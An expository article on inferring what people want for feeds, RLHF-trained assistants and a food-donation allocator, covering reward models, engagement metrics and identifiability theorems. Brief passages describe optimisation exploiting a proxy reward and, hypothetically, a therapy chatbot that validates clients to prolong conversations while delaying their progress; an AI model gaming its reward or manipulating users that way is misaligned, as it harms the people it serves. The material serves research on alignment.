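# Aligning learned systems with a user's best interests and a community's judgement of what is right

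## Wants, interests and judgements: the basic terms

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour its developers have fitted to data about people. Examples include the program that orders a social media feed and an AI assistant. The data record things people did or reported, such as clicks, choices, ratings and votes. Users and the public usually hope that the system will do people good, or that it will act as their community thinks right. The data do not record what is good for people or what their community thinks right, so developers have to infer these. Research on how to do so draws on machine learning, economics, moral philosophy and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision.

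### Three cases

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. When a user opens the feed, the program gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. For each post, a model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, or take any of eleven other actions, such as blocking the author. According to X's documentation for the May release (X, 2026), the model learns what is relevant entirely from users' engagement, meaning their measured use of the product, such as clicks, replies or time spent. To score a post, the program multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports, and adds up the results.

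The model learns the probabilities, but people at X have to pick the weights, which are constants in a configuration file. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Copying a link carried 40 times the weight of a like (Antipov, 2026). Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will take that action, so the weights don't show how many actual likes would offset a report. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying, each adds 0.05 to the score. A one-in-2,000 chance that the viewer will report the post subtracts about 0.12, which is more than the other two add together. None of the fifteen actions on the May list records whether the user was glad, an hour later, to have read the post.

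An AI assistant learns from ratings. Its developer shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better, or puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one sympathises, then suggests practising once and choosing the one or two points that matter most. Many raters would probably pick the warm answer, but their ratings would not show which answer leaves the user better prepared.

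In the remaining case, a system decides for a group. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, takes calls from grocers and other donors with food about to expire, chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and posts the trip for volunteer drivers. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes work with the charity on an algorithm to recommend the recipient. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place, and because staff often chose by convenience, 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the nearest pantry is often not the neediest. Sending it by need means longer drives, which makes it harder for staff to find drivers. Programmes that allocate donated kidneys face the same kind of question when they choose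 among patients.

### Doing, saying, benefiting, judging

People who build these systems often use "preference" for everything they hope to learn from users, but the term covers at least four things that do not always coincide.

A revealed preference is one inferred from a person's behaviour. Suppose somebody opens a feed at eleven at night to check a single message, then spends forty minutes clicking through other people's quarrels. Judging by the clicks, this person prefers quarrels.

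A stated preference is what a person says they want. In a survey the next morning, the same user might ask for fewer quarrels and more posts from friends. That answer may be more considered than the clicks, or it may just sound more respectable.

A person's best interests are what is good for them, whatever they choose, ask for or approve of now. Suppose a student asks an assistant for a finished essay, hands it in and gives the reply a thumbs-up. Behaviour, request and rating all agree here. If the student needed to learn how to write the essay, all of them point the wrong way. (Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person, but the example works on most of their accounts.)

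Finally, people hold views about what is right for everyone. A volunteer driver for the food charity may like short trips and sign up only for those, but still think the food should go to the poorest neighbourhoods first, even if the trips are longer. These views are consistent because the driver is answering two different questions. The same distinction applies to groups. A collective preference is a ranking that some rule produces from what the members want, while a collective judgement is a group's answer to a question about what is true or right. If the charity polled its drivers on which routes they would enjoy and then on who should get the food, it could get opposite results, even with the same ballot paper and counting method.

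*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes finer distinctions, listing six things an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Instructions and intentions both belong to what a person says, but they differ as King Midas's wish differed from what he was after. Informed preferences are what someone would want if they were rational and knew the facts. They lie somewhere between stated preferences and best interests, but Gabriel doubts that they close the gap, for a reason that goes back to David Hume: a person can have all the facts, reason faultlessly about means, and still want something that harms themselves or somebody else.

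Interests also differ from values. Gabriel points out that stealing may be in my interest even though I have no right to do it. Even a complete account of everyone's interests would not show how to weigh one person's against another's, which is most of the difficulty in the food case. Gabriel also cautions that in practice developers can align a system only with people's beliefs about what is right, which may be mistaken. A system could therefore predict a community's judgement perfectly and still act wrongly.

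Much engineering practice overlooks these distinctions. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), training a recommender on clicks and views assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for "what users want, need or value". This combines three assumptions, and each needs its own evidence.

### From comparisons to a trained system

Developers can write down what counts as success for some tasks, but nobody has managed to do so for open-ended conversation. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual workaround relies on people being far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it. Developers collect people's verdicts on examples and fit a scoring function to them. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

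Preference training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters read a prompt and two answers and mark the one they prefer. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. An early one from the AI company Anthropic had eight levels, but the developers trained only on which answer the rater preferred. Lambert warns that the chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

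The next step turns the wins into numbers. Let u(x) be the utility of answer x, a number for how good it is for a person. The Bradley–Terry model connects utilities with choices:

P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

The formula above can be derived by assuming that each option has a positive strength, and that the probability of choosing x over another option is x's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An option with strength 3 is then chosen over one with strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as exp(u), where u is the option's utility, and dividing through gives the formula. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, and the option with the higher utility is chosen with probability of about 0.73 when the difference is 1, 0.88 when it is 2, and 0.95 when it is 3.

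The predicted choices depend only on differences between utilities. Adding 100 to every utility would not change them, so the scale has no zero point above which an answer counts as acceptable. These differences measure how reliably people choose one thing over another, which need not track how much is at stake. If raters pick the better-spelled of two answers 95 times in 100, the model puts the two about 3 units apart. If they split 60 to 40 over which of two medical treatments to recommend, the gap is only 0.4, though a patient's health may depend on the choice. Calling these numbers "utility" makes an assumption about people that fitting the model does not test.

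A reward model is a model that developers train on such comparisons to score new outputs. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer together. Training adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model currently gives to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below, which leads to a stronger adjustment.

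Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no rater has read, which is why it is useful and also much of why it is dangerous. Halpern and colleagues note that it has to generalise to new answers, to new prompts, and from the few people who rated answers to everyone who will use the system.

The last stage trains the assistant itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and hard optimisation finds the places where the proxy is off. Developers therefore charge the assistant for drifting from its starting point. The quantity they maximise is

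average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets how hard the training pushes. In the ideal case the solution is simple: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward).

A larger β makes training amplify small differences in reward. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the higher-reward answer about 55% of the time. With β at 1, the trained assistant also gives that answer 55% of the time, but with β at 10 it does so 88% of the time. Training at the higher β thus turns a slight majority preference among raters into a strong tendency in the assistant, and it would do the same if the 0.2 gap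 were a fitting error.

Companies no longer rely on RLHF alone to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert describes it as one of several components, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. RLHF is still the main method where answers can't be checked automatically, which is the case for most questions about what is good for a person or what is right.

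### From evidence to decision

The feed, the assistant and the food allocator all go through the same five steps, though not with equal care. Each starts with evidence about people. A model of a person uses that evidence to estimate what the person wants or thinks. An aggregation rule, which is a procedure for producing one result from many people's preferences or judgements, then combines the estimates. The system makes a decision, and somebody may check it.

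The cases differ most in how they combine people's input. Lee and colleagues also used comparisons, but they fitted a separate model to each participant, with a weight for each feature of a possible delivery, such as the driving distance, the poverty rate among the recipient's clients and the time since its last donation. These models then vote on each donation, and the charity's staff see the resulting ranking. In standard RLHF, the developer instead fits one reward model to all the raters' comparisons, without a vote. That model treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared opinion. The combining happens during fitting, so it is easy to miss. X gives each user a personal ranking, but the company decided for its users how much a reply should count relative to a like, and set this in the configuration file.

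An error at one step carries into the next because the next step works from an output that no longer contains the facts that would reveal the error. For example, if personal models record what people did as what they thought right, a fair vote among those models cannot correct the mistake.

The check works only if it brings in something from outside the chain. A platform that checks its feed by counting clicks again only repeats the first step. For a single user, the outside reference might be how the person fares later, or what they think of the recommendation afterwards. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of regret. In the usual technical sense, regret is what the platform lost by recommending something less than optimal. The paper instead measures what the user lost by following the recommendation, and finds that few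 studies do so. For a group decision, the outside reference is a standard of rightness, meaning what makes the decision right, as distinct from the procedure that produced it.

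## What behaviour reveals about what a person wants

### The revealed-preference assumption

Developers who use behaviour to infer what people want assume that people choose what they prefer, so their choices show their preferences. Economists have used this assumption since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s. It makes a single choice easy to interpret, since someone who takes an apple when they could have taken a pear prefers the apple. Longer stretches of behaviour are harder to interpret, because each step changes what the person can do next, and people put up with dull steps for the sake of later ones.

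Economists study sequences of choices with dynamic discrete choice methods, and computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that their mathematics is closely related. In both, the analyst assumes that a person acts to maximise total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The analyst then guesses a reward function, works out how somebody with that reward would behave, compares this with the person's recorded behaviour and adjusts the guess. Because people don't choose the same thing every time, the methods add random shocks to the reward of each option. Under the usual assumption about the shocks, the choice probabilities for two options take the same form as in the Bradley–Terry model.

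Inferring what people want from their behaviour can work very well. Google Maps researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes it recommended were 16–24% better, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application. They also describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then predicted that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions. They could not have predicted this from a record of habits alone, because the car tax had hardly varied.

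Driving suits the assumption that behaviour reveals what a person wants. A driver usually chooses a destination before setting off, finds out within the hour whether the route was good, and rarely extends the trip on impulse.

### Two decision-makers in one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips to explain why feeds are different. A party guest empties the bowl without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

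In the paper's model, the platform aims only to make users happy but sees only what they do, so any harm comes from what it infers from their behaviour and not from the profit motive. Each user has an impulsive "system 1", which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective "system 2", which decides whether to open the platform at all.

The user meets items one at a time, and four quantities describe what happens:

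- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. Once it is done, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The paper calls this "moreishness".
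- W is the outside option, meaning what the user could have got from doing something else for the length of one item.

A visit therefore has a wanted stretch and then an unwanted one. The wanted stretch lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The unwanted stretch lasts p/(1 − p) items, and each costs W. Adding them up gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

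The reflective self foresees all this and stays away if the net utility would be negative. The platform observes the length of a visit but not its utility. The revealed-preference assumption holds when p is zero and items are worth about the same, because longer visits can then come only from a higher q, and so mean happier users.

If a user's outside option is worth 1 per item, feed A, which gives 3 per item for 5 items, yields a net gain of 10. Feed B, which gives 0.8 per item for 20 items, yields a net loss of 4. A platform that maximises engagement picks B because the user views more items.

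In the model, a user can end up consuming 20 items from a feed that is worse than the alternative. Let q be 0.8 in both feeds, so that the user wants about 5 items from either. Feed A has v at 3 and p at 0, while feed B has v at 3.2 and p at 15/16. The items the user wants are slightly better in B than in A, but in B they are followed by 15 more items worth nothing. B's total value of 16 is therefore spread over 20 items, an average of 0.8 each.

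A user who foresaw this would never open feed B, so its engagement would be zero. B gets more engagement than A only from users who underestimate its pull or who arrive without choosing to, for example through a video embedded in another site. But foresight gives users only limited protection. If the platform lowers p from 15/16 to 11/12, the visit lasts 16 items and the net utility is zero. The user then has no reason to stay away, and the platform still records more than three times the engagement of feed A.

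Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any platform that can vary only the moreishness of its content, the setting that maximises engagement gives the user no net benefit. If the content becomes slightly more moreish than that, the user quits. The platform's staff would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, with no warning in the session data.

More pull can be good for users, because tempting items are sometimes better items too. Start from feed A and suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 3 + p. By the paper's formulas, the user then does best when p is about 0.55, where visits last about 6 items and the net gain is 11.5, which is higher than in feed A. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.94, where visits last nearly 20 items and the net gain is gone. A platform that started at feed A and raised p for as long as engagement grew would first help its users and then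 undo all of that benefit.

Under the general theorem, the most engaging content can fail to be the most useful in two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less per item. The second can happen even to a person with perfect self-control. Suppose somebody wants to mend a tap. A five-part guide worth 3 per part gives a net gain of 10, while a padded ten-part guide worth 1.5 per part gives 5. The user willingly watches all ten parts because the job isn't finished until the end.

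Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.1 of 3, and the best possible visit lasts 5 items, the paper's bound limits the loss from maximising engagement to about 1.2, out of a possible gain of roughly 10. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) finds, in a different model, that optimising engagement signals can greatly reduce users' utility. But it also finds that a sufficiently patient platform can nearly maximise both engagement and utility by recommending risky items that a user might love alongside the popular ones.

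The theorems show that visit length cannot distinguish feeds like A from feeds like B, but they don't measure p on any real platform or establish how common feeds like B are. Experiments that compare people's choices with their statements, and an audit of Twitter's ranking, bear on that question. Kleinberg and colleagues also chose, without data to settle the matter, to treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's "actual" ones. Someone could argue instead that the user really does enjoy quarrels and that the reflective self is only being respectable.

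### One behaviour, many explanations

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour doesn't fully reveal what they want. Suppose somebody walks to a café every morning. The walk might be a nuisance worth −1 and the coffee worth 3, or the walk might be a pleasure worth 1 and the coffee worth 1. Both accounts give the outing a total of 2 and predict the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even an analyst who knows how the world responds to each action, and how steeply the person discounts the future, can recover the reward only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. In the example, that term shifts value between the walk and the café it leads to.

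The ambiguity does no harm until something changes, such as the café starting to deliver. On the first account, the person should then order in, for a reward of 3 instead of the 2 they get from walking. On the second, they should keep walking, for a reward of 2 instead of the 1 they would get from ordering in. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that, for the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless as long as developers use the inferred reward in the environment where they learned it, but that the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one. An analyst could settle the café case by watching the person in more situations.

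Once the analyst allows that people make systematic mistakes, observing them in more situations no longer helps to identify what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which holds the goals, and a planner, which turns goals into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. Together these produce a policy, which is what the person does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, unrealistically, that an observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and show that the observer still can't work out the goals.

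A user opens the feed at eleven at night and clicks on every quarrel. Let R be a reward that gives 1 for opening a quarrel and 0 for skipping it. At least three explanations fit the user's behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: always takes the action with the highest reward | R: opening 1, skipping 0 | Opens the quarrel |
| Perverse: always takes the action with the lowest reward | −R: opening −1, skipping 0 | Opens the quarrel |
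| Indifferent: opens quarrels whatever the reward is | Anything, including zero everywhere | Opens the quarrel |

The same construction works for a whole life. If the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, all three explanations fit perfectly. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. So whatever a helper does, under some reward function that fits the evidence, the result falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible outcome does.

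Two of these explanations seem silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour doesn't rule them out. Scientists routinely use simplicity in this way to choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through any set of points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of the behaviour. The silly explanations are hardly longer than that, since "do this, whatever the reward" adds perhaps a line of code.

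A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour needs much more detail than the simplest one. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates bias from taste has to include how strong this effect is, for which goods and in which people, and the same details for every other bias. A preference for simplicity therefore leads away from the truth. It also doesn't help distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite, because negating both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs.

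The results about the silly explanations and the minus signs are theorems, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that every sensible explanation is long is only a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence from psychology and the long failure to find a simple one. Obvious fixes don't help much. The paper shows that counting running time as well as length changes nothing important. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the explanations in the table, but still allow hybrids that use one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

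### What a normative assumption adds

People nevertheless guess each other's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the two call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that do not come from observation. This connects directly to moral philosophy, where David Hume argued that facts about what is do not yield a conclusion about what ought to be without a further premise.

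The paper's poker example illustrates such an assumption. Alice holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, have concluded from his manner that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by losing a big pot. The call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites. Most onlookers would say she wants the money. If they could look inside her head, finding her calculating card odds would support their view, but only if they could tell which of her thoughts were about cards.

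A normative assumption can be simple. One example is that people rarely do the exact opposite of what they want, which rules out the perverse planner. Another, which is roughly what Kleinberg and colleagues assume, is that when somebody acts one way on impulse and another way after thinking, the thinking is the better guide. Both assumptions are reasonable, but either can be wrong about a particular person. Assumptions like these also vary with who makes them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Whoever chooses the assumption for a feed with a hundred million users therefore puts some of their own outlook into it.

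Longer records of behaviour do not remove the need for a normative assumption. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers an archive of everything a person has done, and supposes that two possible worlds would produce exactly the same archive but call for different actions. Any procedure that works from the archive will then answer the same way in both worlds. If it is right 70% of the time in one, it can be right at most 30% of the time in the other. Whatever the split, it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Ten more years of the same kind of record would not change this. A reliable statement from the person, an experiment that changes what they face, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible could help. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer would treat a statement such as "I wish I'd gone to bed" as one more action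 to explain, so calling it reliable requires a normative assumption, as does calling a restriction justified.

### Preferences that change as the moment approaches

The discussion so far has treated the person's goals as fixed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people whose ranking of the same options changes with time, which psychologists have often observed. Most methods for inferring preferences assume exponential discounting, where each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, but hyperbolic discounting fits human choices better. In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value, so the first step of delay halves it and later steps reduce it much less.

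The paper's example is a person deciding whether to go to a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising −16, the later benefits 30, and going home 0. Before joining, the person discounts the exercise and benefits because they are in the future, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. At the gym door, the person no longer discounts the exercise, so exercising and getting the benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

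A person's behaviour depends on how they deal with their own change of mind. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, joins the gym and exercises. A naïve person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person predicts that they would go home too, so they never join. All three have the same rewards and the same discounting. An observer who saw only the sophisticated person would find it hard to tell them from someone who doesn't care about fitness.

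Under exponential discounting the three would behave identically, and no other form of discounting keeps a person's preferences consistent over time. Skalse and Abate then ask what an observer could learn from unlimited data about someone who discounts in another way. In nearly every environment where tasks end after a limited number of steps, for each reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best course of action for an exponential discounter. (The exception is where both kinds of discounting treat the very next step alike.) This holds even if the observer knows precisely how the person discounts. The gym-goer's behaviour therefore leaves out the information a helper would need to support their long-run plans. The theorem proves that such pairs of reward functions exist, but it doesn't estimate how often an algorithm would choose the wrong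 one or how much harm that would do.

### Building known biases into the model

One remedy is to include in the model the many biases that psychologists have catalogued. Researchers have built versions of inverse reinforcement learning for people who plan too few steps ahead, discount hyperbolically or dislike risk. Skalse and Abate (2024) report that Chan and colleagues tested many such models and found that a wrong account of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate account reduces them.

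It is less clear how accurate the account has to be. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but that even a mild mistake about how steeply a person discounts, or about what their actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. This result shows what can happen, and the error may be smaller in typical cases. Learning the biases from data instead of specifying them in advance has had limited success. One team that learned the biases and the rewards in separate steps had serious practical difficulties, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to any attempt to learn both from the same behaviour.

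Some assumptions can at least be tested. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers people who sensibly overlook things because attention takes effort. It gives inequalities that hold exactly when a person's choices are consistent with maximising utility while accounting for that effort. The analyst can reject the model if the choices violate the inequalities. Choices that satisfy them are still compatible with a whole set of possible utilities, and may fit other models as well.

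The preferences of people who are still finding out what they like are even harder to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a learner whose average losses from bad choices shrink towards zero over time. In general, an observer of such a learner can identify only the favourite action in each situation, because somebody who has settled on a favourite need not show how they would rank the rest. In a feed, this would reveal what to show a user first but not what to show once that runs out. The observer can recover more by assuming that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But the paper acknowledges that following this rule perfectly would require a person to know the exact value of every option, which somebody who is still learning is unlikely to know.

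### Return visits and other reflective choices

Another remedy is to give more weight to behaviour that involves some thought. In the two-system model, the reflective self decides whether to open the platform, so visits carry information that time on the platform does not. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at how many people come and how often, as well as how long they stay.

Which of the two feeds looks better depends on the exact measure. Suppose the value of users' alternatives is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 per item. All users open feed A, which is worth 3 per item, but only the 30% whose alternative is worth less than 0.8 open feed B. B has longer visits, at 20 items against 5 for A. B also has higher total use, with an average of 6 items per potential user against 5. A has the larger share of people who open it, at 100% against 30%, and it is the feed that leaves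 people better off. A company that switched its measure from visit length to total use could believe it had fixed the problem and still choose B.

Counting visits shows what people want only if they open the app deliberately. Embedded videos bring people in without a deliberate choice, and a habit of reaching for the phone would do the same. The model leaves out habits and any change that the feed causes in what people like. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also connects return visits with benefit. In its model, users come back more often when the content has high utility, and they lose interest with long use. But the paper measures utility by users' ratings, so it assumes that connection and does not test it.

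Platforms can also change something and watch the response, which is one way around the archive problem. Kleinberg and colleagues propose inserting breaks into the feed. Users who are still interested will carry on after a break, while those who are merely hooked will get a chance to leave, so a surge in departures suggests that the content is moreish. Autoplay works in the other direction. If switching it on greatly increases viewing of celebrity gossip but hardly affects science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues add that such interpretations depend on the designer's intuition about how breaks and autoplay affect people, and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

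### Letting users steer the algorithm

The remaining approach relies on users to steer the system through their own behaviour. People know that feeds learn from what they do, and some skip things they would enjoy to avoid being shown more of the same. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models this as a game between users and an engagement-maximising algorithm to study what it takes for such steering to succeed.

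One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The algorithm can play either. The singer is more tempting and holds every user's attention for longer, but calm music is more rewarding for this user. Other users really do prefer the singer. The user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each suggestion, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm isn't told which kind of user it has, so it updates an estimate from what the user accepts and refuses. Users commit to a strategy, and the algorithm plays its best response to it.

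If enough like-minded users would turn the singer down, the algorithm plays calm music from the start and nobody has to give anything up. The burden falls on users in a small minority. Such a user has to refuse the tempting item, losing whatever enjoyment it would have brought, in order to get better suggestions later. Let r(a) be the reward from the tempting item and r(b) the reward from the better one, and let γ be the factor by which the user discounts each further step. Giving in every time is worth r(a)/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting the better item from then on is worth γr(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that the user takes into account:

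planning horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 1 and the singer 0.9, the user has to look more than 10 steps ahead. If the singer is worth only 0.5, 2 steps are enough. The closer the two values are, the further ahead the user has to look to steer the algorithm, and at 0.99 it takes 100 steps. Users who look less far ahead accept the tempting item every time and lose a little at each step. The algorithm has in effect aligned them with its own goal.

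Shirali then adds a button. Pressing it costs the user a small effort c and brings no direct benefit, but the algorithm can see it. This lets users show what kind of user they are without refusing everything tempting. The required horizon falls to

(r(b) − k·r(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a))

where k is the time the better item holds attention divided by the time the tempting one does. Suppose the singer holds attention twice as long, so that k is 0.5. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and an almost effortless button, the horizon falls from 10 steps to about 5.5. If each press costs 0.1, it is 6.5.

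The formula also implies that the button helps least when the temptation is strongest. If the tempting item holds attention ten times as long, k is 0.1 and even a button that takes no effort to use lowers the horizon only to 9.1. The user also still has to refuse the tempting item, because the algorithm maximises engagement and will drop the item only if the user turns it down often enough that showing it is expected to produce less engagement than the alternative. With k at 0.5, that means more than half the time.

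X already gives users signals of roughly this kind, since its ranking formula counts blocks, mutes and reports against a post. Shirali also applies the analysis to chatbots. An engineer who wants a quick answer may have to steer an assistant that benefits from long conversations. A therapy chatbot might keep clients talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress, and in that case the relevant horizon could be weeks.

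The game assumes that users' strategies are available to the algorithm and that users know their own rewards. The second assumption is plausible for somebody choosing music to work to, but not for a client who mistakes reassurance for progress and so would have no reason to press the button.

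## Asking people compared with watching them choose

Asking people what they want can fill gaps left by watching their behaviour. Someone who keeps clicking on quarrels can still say they want to see fewer of them, and people can state preferences about situations they have never faced. But people often struggle to put what they want into words, and some claim more respectable tastes than they have. Researchers have now compared the two kinds of evidence directly in several studies, and neither is better in every case.

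### Choices against written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. It opens with a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with a very long layover, which the traveller would have refused but didn't think to rule out.

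Ellis and Huang asked 267 adults in the United States to choose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar problems for them, with their earlier choices on the screen and at least a minute to write. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. They had a reason to take care, since an agent's decision could determine their bonus. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's first 13 choices and another copy the subject's instructions, then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted.

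The agent given a person's past choices predicted 74% of their new ones, compared with 71% for the agent given their written instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about them. The advantage of choices over instructions was statistically reliable but small, less than half a question out of 13. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they came from the harder problems. Two choices from easy problems predicted less well, probably because nearly everybody answers those the same way.

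The instructions did worse because most subjects didn't find the right words for their preferences, even though writing could convey them. When Claude wrote instructions from a subject's 13 choices, an agent that followed them reached 73%, about the same as with the choices themselves. The subjects' own texts averaged 239 characters and relied on words such as "highest" and "chance". Claude's averaged 1,546 characters and used "expected" and "value" far more often.

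Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Many people who prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40 switch to the larger prize when both chances are divided by four, leaving a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules this out, because cutting both chances by the same factor shouldn't change which option is better. Someone who switches has to explain how much they value certainty as well as how they feel about money. In the experiment, each additional reversal of this general kind went with a drop of 4.1 points in the accuracy of a subject's instructions, but only 2.6 points in the accuracy of their choices.

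Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang also asked subjects which agent should decide for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by letting each user decide whether to give instructions or make choices.

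The experiment scores both agents against what subjects chose later. If somebody writes "don't let me take long shots" and then takes three more, the experiment treats the instruction as the mistake. Ellis and Huang leave open the cases where statements and choices differ for a reason, such as impatience or a wish to look good. Their result is about communicating a preference, and it cannot show whether statements or choices come closer to a person's interests.

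### What people say they value in an AI's answers

An AI assistant's answers can differ from one another in dozens of ways, far more than lotteries do. The main public data for comparing what people say they value in such answers with how they rate them come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Its 1,500 participants first reported how important it was to them that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and rated each answer. These ratings are also self-reports, but they concern specific answers rather than AI in general.

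Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these rated answers, from 1,396 participants and 21 models. Among answers to the same message, an answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, other things equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists and headings went with a rating 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusals or disclaimers with a rating 2.1 points lower. The survey had no questions about any of these features. It covered seven other attributes, and Chen and colleagues built a text measure of each, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, participants who gave an attribute high priority in the survey did not put detectably more weight on its text measure when they rated answers.

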